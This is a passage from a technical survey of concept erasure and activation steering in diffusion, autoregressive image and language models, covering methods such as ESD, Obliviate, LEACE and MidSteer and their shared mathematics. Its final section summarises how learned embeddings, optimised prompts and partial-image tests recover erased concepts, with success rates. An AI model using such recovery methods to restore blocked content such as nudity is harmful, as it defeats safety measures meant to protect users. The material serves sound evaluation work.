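*EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts ESD to Janus-Pro, a model of this kind. Applying ESD unchanged damaged the images and generalised poorly. After "nudity" was erased, prompts containing "naked" still produced it. Most patches in an image are unrelated to the concept, so training on single patches mainly disturbs the rest of the picture. *EAR* therefore sums the loss over groups of neighbouring tokens and ignores groups whose loss is small. The paper starts from ESD's formula, replacing the empty prompt with a harmless substitute, but its printed loss only trains the model to match its output for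 the substitute and omits the push away from the concept.

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, restored that push. Let z be the logits for the next visual token, x the part of the image generated so far, and c the unwanted concept. Their target is

z_target = z(x, no prompt) − η[z(x, c) − z(x, no prompt)].

Earlier attempts computed the two predictions from separately generated images. After a few tokens the images no longer matched, so the difference between the predictions reflected the mismatch between the images more than the concept. Shakibania and colleagues compute both predictions from the same partial image. ESD did this from the start, since its teacher makes both predictions on one noisy latent.

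They also train on every token of a generated image at once and match the whole distribution over tokens. Training on only the most likely target token worked nearly as well for erasure but worsened FID on the model Liquid from 15.41 to 23.24. Many different visual tokens can continue a picture equally well, so training toward only one lowers image quality unnecessarily.

The table shows how often a detector found nudity in the images Janus-Pro generated from Schramowski and colleagues' prompts from real users and from a set of adversarial prompts.

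| Method | Real users' prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Janus-Pro | 14.39% | 55.79% | 12.39 |
| Negative prompt | 10.74% | 18.95% | 13.74 |
| EAR | 6.02% | 11.58% | 31.63 |
| Obliviate | 5.15% | 1.05% | 12.31 |

Logos were easy to erase. The Coca-Cola logo appeared in 87.77 percent of Janus-Pro's images before the edit and 0.18 percent afterward. Gore was much harder to erase. The detector flagged 94.74 percent of images before the edit and still flagged 77.83 percent afterward. Erasing several concepts at once also weakened the effect. With one or two object classes erased, the detector found none of them, but with five erased, it found them in 47.56 percent of images.

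The wording of the concept also affected how well erasure worked. A long description worked better for nudity, but for the logo, the brand name worked far better than a description of its white lettering on red. On the model Emu3-Gen, the logo still appeared in 4.14 percent of images after erasure with the brand name, compared with 91.19 percent after erasure with the description.

Another family of models predicts a whole grid of tokens at a time, starting at low resolution and moving to finer ones, so an error in a coarse grid affects every later grid. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) introduced an erasure method for these models that adds auxiliary visual tokens to stop errors from building up. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) also reports that a direct adaptation of ESD fails badly, and that tokens generated by the original model under a neutral prompt stabilise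 training. Even with these tokens, editing the full model changed the style of unrelated images.

The failure isn't inevitable, though. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleErasure*, adapted two versions of ESD to a coarse-to-fine model called Infinity, and the better one reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a detector from 1,042 to 296. Their own method reached 182 without changing the weights. It guides the logits by

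z_guided = z_uncond + β(z_safe − z_unsafe),

which is Jain and colleagues' rule for negative prompts, with a safe concept in place of the user's prompt. The sampler uses this rule only at intermediate resolutions and only for the parts of the image that seem related to the unsafe concept. When Wang and colleagues removed the restriction to related parts of the image, the share of unsafe images fell from 9.99 to 3.65 percent, but FID rose from 2.91 to 73.11.

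## What the methods share and where they differ

Guidance, concept sliders, most forms of erasure and steering vectors follow the same recipe. The developer picks two conditions, such as a prompt with a concept and one without it, and computes the same quantity under each. The program then scales the difference and adds or subtracts it:

new value = starting value + strength × (value under condition 1 − value under condition 2)

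Classifier-free guidance uses the difference between noise predictions with and without the prompt. Erased Stable Diffusion uses the same difference with a negative strength and trains the model to output the result. A concept slider uses the difference between predictions for two opposite prompts, Erasure of Language Memory compares log probabilities after two prefixes, and a steering vector is a difference between average activations.

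Other methods fit the recipe less obviously. Classifier guidance follows a gradient that is itself a difference between two scores. Kumari and colleagues train a model's prediction for "Grumpy Cat" to match its prediction for "cat", which is equivalent to adding the difference between the two at a strength of 1. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning is an exception because it pushes activations toward a random vector.

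| Method | Contrast | What changes | When the program computes the contrast | Same shift for every input? | Extra cost during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | Score with and without a label, from a classifier | Output | Every sampling step | No | A forward and backward pass through the classifier per step |
| Classifier-free guidance, negative prompts | Noise predictions for two prompts | Output | Every sampling step | No | One more run of the model per step |
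| Plug and Play Language Models | Gradient of an attribute's log probability | Activations | Every token | No | Several forward and backward passes per token |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Noise predictions with and without the prompt | Weights | During training | No | None |
| Concept slider | Noise predictions for opposite prompts, or pairs of images | Weights | During training | No | Very little |
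| Unified Concept Editing | Layer outputs for a concept and its replacement | Weights | Once, before generation | No | None |
| Erasure of Language Memory | Token probabilities after two prefixes | Weights | During training | No | None |
| Steering vector | Mean activations with and without the concept | Activations | Once, before generation | Yes | One vector addition per steered layer |
| Projecting out a steering vector | Mean activations with and without the concept | Activations or weights | Once, before generation | No | Very little, or none in the weights |

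Guidance recomputes the contrast during sampling, so it can respond to the image as it forms. A fixed vector can't, but this may not be necessary. Meral and colleagues found that one set of vectors for the whole sampling process recovered nearly as much of the reward gain as separate sets for the early and late steps. Vectors fitted on images 512 pixels wide also worked at 768 and 1,024 pixels.

The methods also differ in how easily someone can undo them. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting language models on eight criteria. It rates steering and small adapters as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. Reversibility is useful to a developer who wants to adjust a model while it runs, but it is a weakness for erasure because someone could restore the removed concept. The paper also rates steering vectors made from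 differences between activations as needing little compute and data, but finds only mixed evidence that several vectors combine well.

### What a difference of scores means

Subtracting two scores at the same noisy image x gives

∇log p(x | c₁) − ∇log p(x | c₂) = ∇log [p(c₁ | x) / p(c₂ | x)].

The ratio on the right is the odds that the image shows c₁ and not c₂. The difference therefore points in the direction where a small change to the image raises these odds fastest. As with concept sliders, adding it with strength η multiplies each image's probability by these odds raised to the power η.

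This again assumes exact scores. Even then, the finished images wouldn't exactly follow the intended distribution, because reweighting noisy images at every step gives a different result from reweighting clean images and then adding noise.

A steering vector has no such meaning by itself. If μ₁ is the mean activation with the concept and μ₀ the mean without it, the difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ only connects the centres of the two groups. To relate it to odds, one needs an assumption about how the activations are distributed. Suppose both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. The gradient of the log odds at an activation h is then

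∇log [p(concept | h) / p(no concept | h)] = Σ⁻¹δ.

This gradient is the same for every h, so adding a fixed vector makes sense. But it points in the direction of δ only in special cases, mainly when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix (equal variance in all directions). If δ is (1, 1) and the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, the gradient is (0.25, 1). Increasing the second number then raises the odds four times as fast as increasing the first, but the steering vector changes both equally.

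The same formula explains when guidance behaves like a steering vector. If two groups of clean images are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by δ, adding noise of variance σ² changes the covariance to Σ + σ²I. The scores then differ by (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹δ, which at high noise is almost exactly δ/σ². This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a plain mean shift nearly reproduced full guidance during the noisier steps.

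Guidance compares two predictions made from the same noisy image, so only the prompt can cause the difference between them. A steering vector is usually computed from activations on different texts or images, so it includes other differences between them as well as the intended concept.

A vector that raises the odds at one layer may not change the output as intended, because the effect also depends on how later layers respond. Researchers who use steering vectors generally rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues argue only that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice, without assuming that the hypothesis holds for every concept or layer.

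### A rank-one adapter is a steering vector with a variable weight

For a layer with weight matrix W and input z, Meral and colleagues describe a rank-1 adapter baᵀ as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight:

(W + baᵀ)z = Wz + (a · z)b.

If a is (1, −1), a rank-1 adapter adds 2b for the input (3, 1) and −2b for the input (1, 3). A rank-4 adapter adds four such vectors, each with its own weight.

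Projecting out a steering vector s of length 1 fits the same formula, with b = −s and a = Wᵀs. The developer calculates a and b instead of training them.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes these edits with a single formula, in which a layer computes Wz plus a constant called the bias. A low-rank adapter changes W, a steering vector changes the bias, and ordinary fine-tuning of the layer changes both. A developer can therefore store a steering vector in the model file as a new bias, provided the program would otherwise add the vector at every position.

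Across a whole network, weight changes and activation shifts match only approximately. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) prove that the two are equivalent to first order, meaning for small changes, and warn that the equivalence may fail for larger ones. They trained shifts at the output of each block and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04 percent as many trained parameters. Training weights and shifts together worked better than training either alone, so the two aren't fully interchangeable.

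An input-dependent weight doesn't always help. On one of Meral and colleagues' video models, an adapter recovered 69.7 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, while constant vectors with the same number of parameters recovered 111.9 percent.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest possible change

A separate line of research defines erasure precisely. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) aims to prevent every linear classifier from detecting a concept in a model's activations. Let X be the activation and let Z be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor of Z from X does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

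Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to zero covariance between X and Z. If a share p of the examples contains the concept, then

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance is therefore the steering vector δ multiplied by a number, and it is zero exactly when the two groups have the same mean. When the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss at the group's mean. So if the two means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than one that gives the same answer for every input.

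Adding a steering vector to every activation doesn't erase a concept in this sense. The shift moves both group means by the same amount, so the distance between them and the activations' covariance with the label don't change. A linear classifier with an adjusted threshold works as well as before.

Many edits do achieve zero covariance, including replacing every activation with zero. Belrose and colleagues look for the one that changes the activations least:

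minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z) = 0,

where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. Their solution first subtracts the mean activation μ and whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It finds the part of the whitened activation that lies along the difference between the groups, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original activation. For a single concept and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

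r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] · δ.

The edit moves the activation along the steering vector δ, but sets the distance using Σ⁻¹δ, which is the direction of the log-odds gradient in the Gaussian case.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, show when this reduces to ordinary projection. If the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, both μ and Σ drop out. Writing s for δ scaled to length 1, the formula becomes

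r(h) = h − (s · h)s.

With h = (3, 4) and s = (1, 0), subtracting the component along s once gives (0, 4). Subtracting it twice gives h − 2(s · h)s = (−3, 4), the mirror image of h, which replaces the concept with its opposite. Gaintseva and colleagues call this switching and prove that, under the same two assumptions, it is the smallest change that reverses the sign of the covariance.

Projection makes the group means equal even without these assumptions, so it always achieves linear guardedness. The assumptions are needed only to show that no smaller change would achieve this. Suppose the two numbers in an activation each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and only the first differs on average between the groups. Projection still turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). LEACE turns it into (3.2, 4), because it removes only the part of the first number that can't be predicted from the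 second, and the prediction here is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The average squared change is 0.36 for LEACE and 1 for projection.

### Turning horses into motorcycles

Switching concepts by reflection works in both directions. Suppose the first number in an activation measures "horse" and the second measures "motorcycle", both relative to the average. Reflecting the activation along the difference between the two concepts swaps the numbers, so the horse (3, 0) becomes the motorcycle (0, 3), but a request for a motorcycle also produces a horse.

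Gaintseva and colleagues' method, MidSteer, avoids this by using separate labels for the source concept, Z₁, and the target concept, Z₂. It looks for the smallest change that satisfies

Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂).

With c₁ and c₂ as the original covariances of X with Z₁ and Z₂, and again an invertible Σ, the solution for one pair of concepts is

r(x) = x + [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)] · (c₂ − c₁).

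The bracket measures how much of the source concept is present, and the edit replaces that amount with an equal amount of the target concept. In the example, with c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0, 1) and an identity covariance matrix, (3, 0) still becomes (0, 3), but (0, 3) doesn't change. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE.

The researchers tested the method on two language models, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and two image generators, SDXL and SANA. They edited self-attention layer outputs in the language models and cross-attention layer outputs in the image generators. LEACE-Switch, the third method in their comparison, is reflection with LEACE's correction for the mean and covariance. The table shows how strongly "motorcycle" appeared in the output. The image scores come from CLIP, and the text scores are GPT-4o-mini ratings from 0 to 10.

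| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, asked for horses | 49.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| SDXL, asked for motorcycles | 70.7 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 2, asked about horses | 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 2, asked about motorcycles | 9.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 9.8 |

Reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer all made SDXL draw motorcycles when asked for horses, but only MidSteer left requests for motorcycles unaffected. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, which correct for the covariance, also changed pictures of cows, a related animal, less than reflection did. The FID between steered and unsteered pictures of cows was 42.7 for reflection, 25.2 for LEACE-Switch and 23.9 for MidSteer. For legislators, the least related concept in the test, reflection changed the images slightly less than the other two methods.

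Abstract concepts gave less consistent results. In the switch from toxicity to helpfulness on Llama 2, MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 at the highest strength without reducing helpfulness, though the decline was uneven across strengths. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary steering lowered toxicity slightly more, to 0.239 versus 0.245 at MidSteer's best setting, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.081 to 0.031. In the switch from violence to peace on SDXL, MidSteer made "peace" appear most strongly, but it also changed images of anger more than ordinary steering did.

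### How well the assumptions hold

Real activations clearly don't have an identity covariance matrix, but the evidence for how much this matters is indirect. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with an older projection method that also achieves linear guardedness but ignores correlations between features and doesn't correct for the mean. With LLaMA-7B, the average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the older method. Guessing each token from its overall frequency gives 2.90, so the older method made the model's predictions worse than those of a model that ignores context. Across all seven models, the older method raised the error by 0.60 to 1.51 bits per byte more than LEACE did. Removing the same number of random directions from LLaMA-7B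 did no measurable harm.

Gaintseva and colleagues found the same pattern in their erasure tests. With Qwen2.5-7B at strength 3, LEACE lowered the score for horses from 8.7 to 0.6 and kept the scores for five other concepts at 8.3 or above. Projection at the same strength lowered the horse score only to 3.6 and reduced the other scores to between 3.9 and 5.1. Estimating the covariance took less than half an hour for each model they timed. They used 50,000 prompts, although about 5,000 were enough in a test on Llama 2.

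In the theorems, a strength of 1 means complete linear erasure for LEACE and a complete switch for MidSteer. This setting worked on SDXL but had almost no effect on Llama 2, where LEACE lowered the score for horses only from 8.6 to 8.5. One likely reason is that the edit applies only to the self-attention outputs, so the word "horse" in the prompt can still reach later layers through the residual stream. The Llama 2 results in the table use strength 3. At that strength, LEACE reverses the sign of the covariance and doubles its size instead of making it zero, and MidSteer overshoots its target in a similar way. The proofs that the two methods make the smallest possible changes don't apply at such strengths.

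Linear guardedness is also a limited form of erasure. Two groups with equal means can still differ in their spread, and a nonlinear classifier can use that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a linear score can still help rank examples by group when the means are equal. For example, if one group always scores 0 and the other scores −1, −1 and 2, both average 0, but the second group has the lower score two times out of three. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one direction, which doesn't necessarily remove what a language model knows about the concept.

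Gaintseva and colleagues describe standard steering for erasure as a special case of LEACE. This is true of projection, but not of adding a fixed vector, which is the more common method in language models. It isn't strictly true of *CASteer* as published either, because CASteer leaves activations with a negative component unchanged while changing others, which no affine formula (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can do.

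The theorems also don't cover guidance. Classifier-free guidance adds the difference between two full runs of a neural network, and this difference is generally not an affine function of the noisy image. Guidance also doesn't require zero covariance with a label or minimise the change to the prediction. A similar result for guidance would have to describe how the changes at every sampling step affect the finished image, whereas LEACE and MidSteer are optimal only for the activations at a single layer.

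## What each line of work cited of the other

Two groups can arrive at similar formulas without borrowing from each other. Researchers may have had the same idea independently, taken it from a common older source, or brought it with them when they moved between images and text. Reference lists help distinguish these cases, and they show that research on image and language models was never fully separate, although papers often did not cite the closest work in the other field.

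### Six reference lists

The table covers six papers and shows which of eight central works each one cites. It is a hand check of only these papers, so it can't measure how often the two fields cite each other in general. A dash means that the work is the paper itself or appeared after it.

| Cited work | Classifier-free guidance | Erased Stable Diffusion | Concept Sliders | Erasure of Language Memory | MidSteer | Meral and colleagues |
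|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Classifier-free guidance | – | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | – | – | yes | yes | no | no |
| Concept Sliders | – | – | – | no | no | no |
| Plug and Play Language Models | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Activation Addition | – | – | no | no | yes | yes |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | – | – | – | no | yes | yes |
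| Representation engineering | – | – | yes | no | yes | yes |

None of the six citing papers cites Plug and Play Language Models, which is older than all of them. Erasure of Language Memory is a method for editing text models, but its paper cites only two of the eight works, both about images. The MidSteer paper, by Gaintseva and colleagues, tests its method on image generators as well as language models, but cites only the three papers on steering language models. The table lists those three only as cited works, so it doesn't show whether they cite work on guidance, GANs or word vectors.

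Searching by author name would have given some wrong answers. The "Zou et al., 2023" cited in the paper on Erasure of Language Memory is about adversarial prompts, not representation engineering, though Andy Zou led work on both. MidSteer's reference list includes Contrastive Activation Addition twice, once under Rimsky and once under Panickssery, two surnames used by the same first author.

A citation can also be weak evidence that one paper drew on another. *Concept Sliders* cites Dhariwal and Nichol's work on classifier guidance only in a list of text-to-image models, although their models took class labels rather than text.

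### Common ancestors

Dathathri and colleagues took more than the idea and the name of their method from Nguyen and colleagues' image generator. They also modelled their updates on its sampler, which is an approximate version of a Langevin algorithm, a statistical method for drawing samples from a distribution. In its simplest form, the algorithm repeats the step

x ← x + (δ/2) · ∇log p(x) + √δ · z,

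where δ is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. To sample from p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x) instead, one adds ∇log p(a | x) to the gradient.

Dhariwal and Nichol note that the standard way of training and sampling diffusion models is equivalent to an earlier approach by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, who sampled with Langevin dynamics. They credit earlier work on diffusion models for the classifier's gradient.

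The product p(x) · p(a | x) was also used earlier in language research. Dathathri and colleagues point out that translation researchers had ranked candidate translations by p(x) · p(y | x), where y is the sentence to translate and x is a candidate translation. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication over a noisy channel.

Plug and Play Language Models and classifier guidance both drew on the same earlier work, which is a good explanation for their resemblance. Dhariwal and Nichol may have known about the language method, but they didn't need it to develop classifier guidance, because diffusion research already contained all the parts.

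Erased Stable Diffusion also has older roots. Gandikota and colleagues trace it to energy-based models, which give each image x an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to e^(−E(x)). Adding the energies for two conditions multiplies their probabilities. Subtracting one favours images that meet condition A but not condition B:

E(x) = E_A(x) − ηE_B(x), so p(x) ∝ p_A(x) / p_B(x)^η.

The score is the negative gradient of the energy, −∇E(x), so scores and noise predictions can be summed in the same way as energies. Yilun Du and colleagues combined energy-based models this way in 2020, and Nan Liu and colleagues extended the approach to diffusion models in 2022.

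Gandikota and colleagues then cite a precedent from language research, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) by Timo Schick, Sahana Udupa and Hinrich Schütze, which they say used "a similar observation" to reduce undesirable output from language models. They mention it alongside Safe Latent Diffusion and classifier-free guidance, and the only step they claim as their own is using such a difference to train a model. So they knew of the parallel in language models by early 2023, but they say their inspiration came from energy-based models.

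### Authors who worked on both

Some ideas moved between the fields because the same people worked in both. One of the earliest went from images to text through Jason Yosinski, an author of both Plug and Play papers.

David Bau and some of his co-authors worked on both image models and language models. Bau co-wrote a 2020 paper on editing GANs and a 2022 paper on editing facts in GPT, then the papers on Erased Stable Diffusion, Unified Concept Editing, Concept Sliders and Erasure of Language Memory. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the GPT paper and the paper on Unified Concept Editing, which adapts fact-editing formulas for use in image models. The paper on Erased Stable Diffusion reviews work on editing GANs and language models in the same paragraph.

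Erasure of Language Memory provides the strongest evidence that ideas passed from image diffusion to language models. Gandikota and colleagues write that Erased Stable Diffusion inspired it, and they credit both classifier-free guidance and Sanchez and colleagues' version of it for text. They cite no work on GANs or word vectors.

They don't cite *Concept Sliders* either, even though Gandikota is the first author of both papers and the two targets have the same form, down to the symbols c₊, c₋ and η. Gandikota must have known the earlier formula, so a "no" in the table doesn't mean that authors were unaware of a work.

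The paper on Erasure of Language Memory, by Gandikota and colleagues, is also indirectly linked to representation engineering. Its co-author Samuel Marks had a part in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, as did Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others who had developed representation engineering. Gandikota and colleagues compared their own method with that activation-based one but did not cite the earlier steering papers.

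### Steering vectors: parallel work, then borrowing

Representation engineering appeared in October 2023, and *Concept Sliders* cited it in November for one part of that work, a low-rank adapter trained with a contrastive loss to control concepts in language models. The citation comes at the end of a paragraph on directions in GANs and diffusion models.

The two groups probably developed their adapters independently. A month leaves little time to design and test a new method, and the slider's formula extends the one for Erased Stable Diffusion, from earlier that year. LECO had already turned that method into an adjustable adapter. Both groups did use low-rank adapters, which began in language models. Gandikota and colleagues credit Simo Ryu's code project with bringing these adapters to diffusion models.

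The early history of fixed steering vectors is harder to reconstruct. *MidSteer*, by Gaintseva and colleagues, describes activation steering as a technique that emerged mainly in language models and "more recently" in diffusion models. But one of its diffusion examples, Mingi Kwon and colleagues' work on the U-Net's bottleneck, appeared in October 2022, ten months before Activation Addition. Meral and colleagues point to an even earlier example, a 2017 paper in which Paul Upchurch and colleagues edited images by moving an image network's features in a fixed direction.

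Language research had its own precedents, including a 2019 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, which showed that a pre-trained language model can be steered to reproduce arbitrary sentences. Dathathri and colleagues call this paper "interesting but tangential". In 2022 Subramani and two other colleagues published *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*.

Kwon's group and Turner's may have found their methods independently, or both may have drawn on earlier work that did arithmetic on GAN latents and word vectors. The dates rule out only that Kwon's group took the idea from Activation Addition, which came later.

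By 2026, image researchers were borrowing from language-model research and citing it. Meral and colleagues describe their averaged vectors as a counterpart of the mean differences in Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition. They also cite a 2025 study in which Viacheslav Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors for language models with reinforcement learning on a mathematics reward. Those vectors matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning, and Meral and colleagues then obtained a similar result for image models. Gaintseva and colleagues built MidSteer on LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues had tested on language models. Neither of these image papers, both from 2026, shares an author with the three language-model steering papers, so shared authors don't explain the borrowing.

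### Similar work under different names

Some of these parallels were hard to find because researchers used different vocabulary. Dathathri and colleagues called making text less toxic detoxification, Schick and colleagues called their method self-debiasing, and Du and colleagues wrote about composition. Ho and Salimans cite no work on controlling language models. They believed that nobody had yet explored subtracting a score, as classifier-free guidance does with the score computed without a label. That may be true for diffusion models, but Dathathri and colleagues had already followed a negative gradient to detoxify text.

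Related arithmetic also appeared in language models under names other than "guidance". Gandikota and colleagues mention two methods that use ratios of probabilities to change a model's behaviour: an "emulator" for fine-tuning (2023) and "decoding-time realignment" (2024).

Prompt tuning, a 2021 method for language models, trains the embeddings of a few artificial prompt tokens and leaves the model unchanged. Textual Inversion, a 2022 method for image models, learns an embedding for a new word that stands for a concept. Meral and colleagues list both as ways to adapt a frozen model with parameters that are the same for every input.

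Differences between weights also have several names. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota and colleagues credit Norm Inui, who found a direction for editing images by merging two overfitted low-rank adapters. They don't cite earlier work by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues on "task arithmetic", which adds and subtracts the weight changes from fine-tuning.

The closest hidden match is between Unified Concept Editing and MidSteer. One group called its method model editing and the other called its method steering, but both replace one concept with another by a direct calculation. Let c be the text embedding of the old concept and c′ that of its replacement. Let C be the sum of cⱼcⱼᵀ over the concepts to preserve, and assume that C has an inverse. For a single edited concept, the new weights in Unified Concept Editing have the same effect as keeping the old weights and changing every text embedding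 x to

x + [cᵀC⁻¹x / (1 + cᵀC⁻¹c)] · (c′ − c).

MidSteer's formula for an activation x has the same structure:

x + [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)] · (c₂ − c₁).

Both formulas estimate how much of the old concept is in x, then add the difference between the two concepts, scaled by that amount. The extra 1 in the first formula makes the edit a compromise between replacing the old concept and preserving the others. The 1 disappears if the developer gives the replacement a very large weight. MidSteer also subtracts the mean activation, and it derives c₁ and c₂ from labelled examples instead of the concepts' names.

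Gaintseva and colleagues describe their work as the first to formalise concept switching as a distinct affine problem. That may be true of their formulation with covariances, but Unified Concept Editing, a 2023 paper they don't cite, includes a very similar formula for replacing a concept.

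## Tests of whether erased image concepts are gone

If an edited model no longer draws a church on request, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer do so when given the word "church". The 2023 paper on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) claimed that nobody could circumvent its erasure, even with access to the weights. Later that year, Minh Pham and colleagues showed that learned inputs could make models generate concepts that ESD and other methods had erased.

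Researchers have built recovery tests that change the generation process, the activations or the weights. A test that fails to recover the concept doesn't prove that it is gone, since a different test might bring it back. A successful recovery can also mislead, because many tests use pictures of the concept or information from the original model, and the concept may come from those rather than from the erased model.

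### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which an edit can work. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who helped develop ESD, are among the authors. Bayes' rule makes the distinction easier to see. For a prompt c, the model's probability for an image x is

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x).

The factor p(x) is the image's probability without any prompt, and the prompt guides generation through the factor p(c | x). Guidance-based avoidance changes p(c | x), so the prompt "church" produces other pictures. Destruction-based removal lowers p(x) for pictures of churches, which makes them unlikely under any prompt. If a model run without a prompt draws a church once in 1,000 images, it would still do so after pure avoidance, but not after complete destruction.

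ESD trains only the prediction for the concept's prompt, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only how cross-attention responds to text, so both should produce avoidance. Lu and colleagues tested UCE, the two versions of ESD and four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. The developer generates pictures of the concept and adjusts the weights to make the model's noise predictions on them worse. The task-vector method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the concept, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights:

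W = W₀ − 1.75 · (W_tuned − W₀)

RECE repeats UCE's calculation. After each edit, it finds a text embedding that still produces the concept and redirects that embedding too. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them.

The researchers erased ten objects, including churches, golf balls and English springers, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They measured accuracy only for objects, by counting how often a classifier's first choice was the erased object. They judged styles by CLIP scores.

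### Optimised inputs

The table shows these accuracies in percent. The learned embedding is an embedding for a new word, fitted to pictures of the concept as in Textual Inversion. The optimised prompt consists of ordinary tokens found by automated search. The last column shows how well the edited model still drew other concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Unrelated concepts |
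|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

All seven methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. A learned embedding brought the object back in most images from UCE, ESD-x and RECE. RECE had resisted the optimised prompts fairly well. The learned embedding was probably more effective against RECE because an embedding can take any values, while a prompt has to consist of existing tokens. ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention, produced the object about half as often as ESD-x.

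The embedding is learned from 100 pictures of the concept, so it might carry the concept into a model that has lost it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same procedure recovered almost nothing from the model erased with gradient ascent. But gradient ascent also made the model much worse at drawing unrelated objects, so some of its resistance to recovery may come from general damage, which would make it harder to draw anything from a learned embedding.

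The table shows the same trade-off. STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent best resisted the learned embedding but harmed other concepts the most, while UCE harmed them the least and was the easiest to reverse.

Lu and colleagues also examined the images generated as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the concept degraded gradually and shifted toward a nearby one. With ESD, the change was more abrupt, and the replacement images were more varied, like those a model generates without a prompt. This fits the idea that ESD steers the model away from the concept. However, some methods appeared to destroy the concept in one test and steer away from it in another, so the division isn't strict.

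### Visual context

Two further tests give the erased model the original prompt and a partial picture, with no optimisation. In the inpainting test, the researchers cover the centre of a picture of the concept and the erased model fills it in. In the completion test, the original model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the erased model performs the rest.

| Method | Inpainting, accuracy | Inpainting, CLIP score of the filled area | Completion after 5 steps, accuracy | Completion after 10 steps, accuracy |
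|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The inpainting accuracies overstate recovery. The covered square is 225 pixels wide in a 512-pixel-wide picture, about 19 percent of the area. The classifier classifies the whole picture, so it can often recognise the object from the 81 percent that the erased model did not generate. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for the unedited model.

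Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in their CLIP scores by computing them only on the filled area. The unedited model scored 29.5, and every erased model scored lower. The ranking also changes, with ESD-u scoring slightly lower than gradient ascent. These gaps are small relative to the variation in a single method's scores, which was typically 2 to 3 points.

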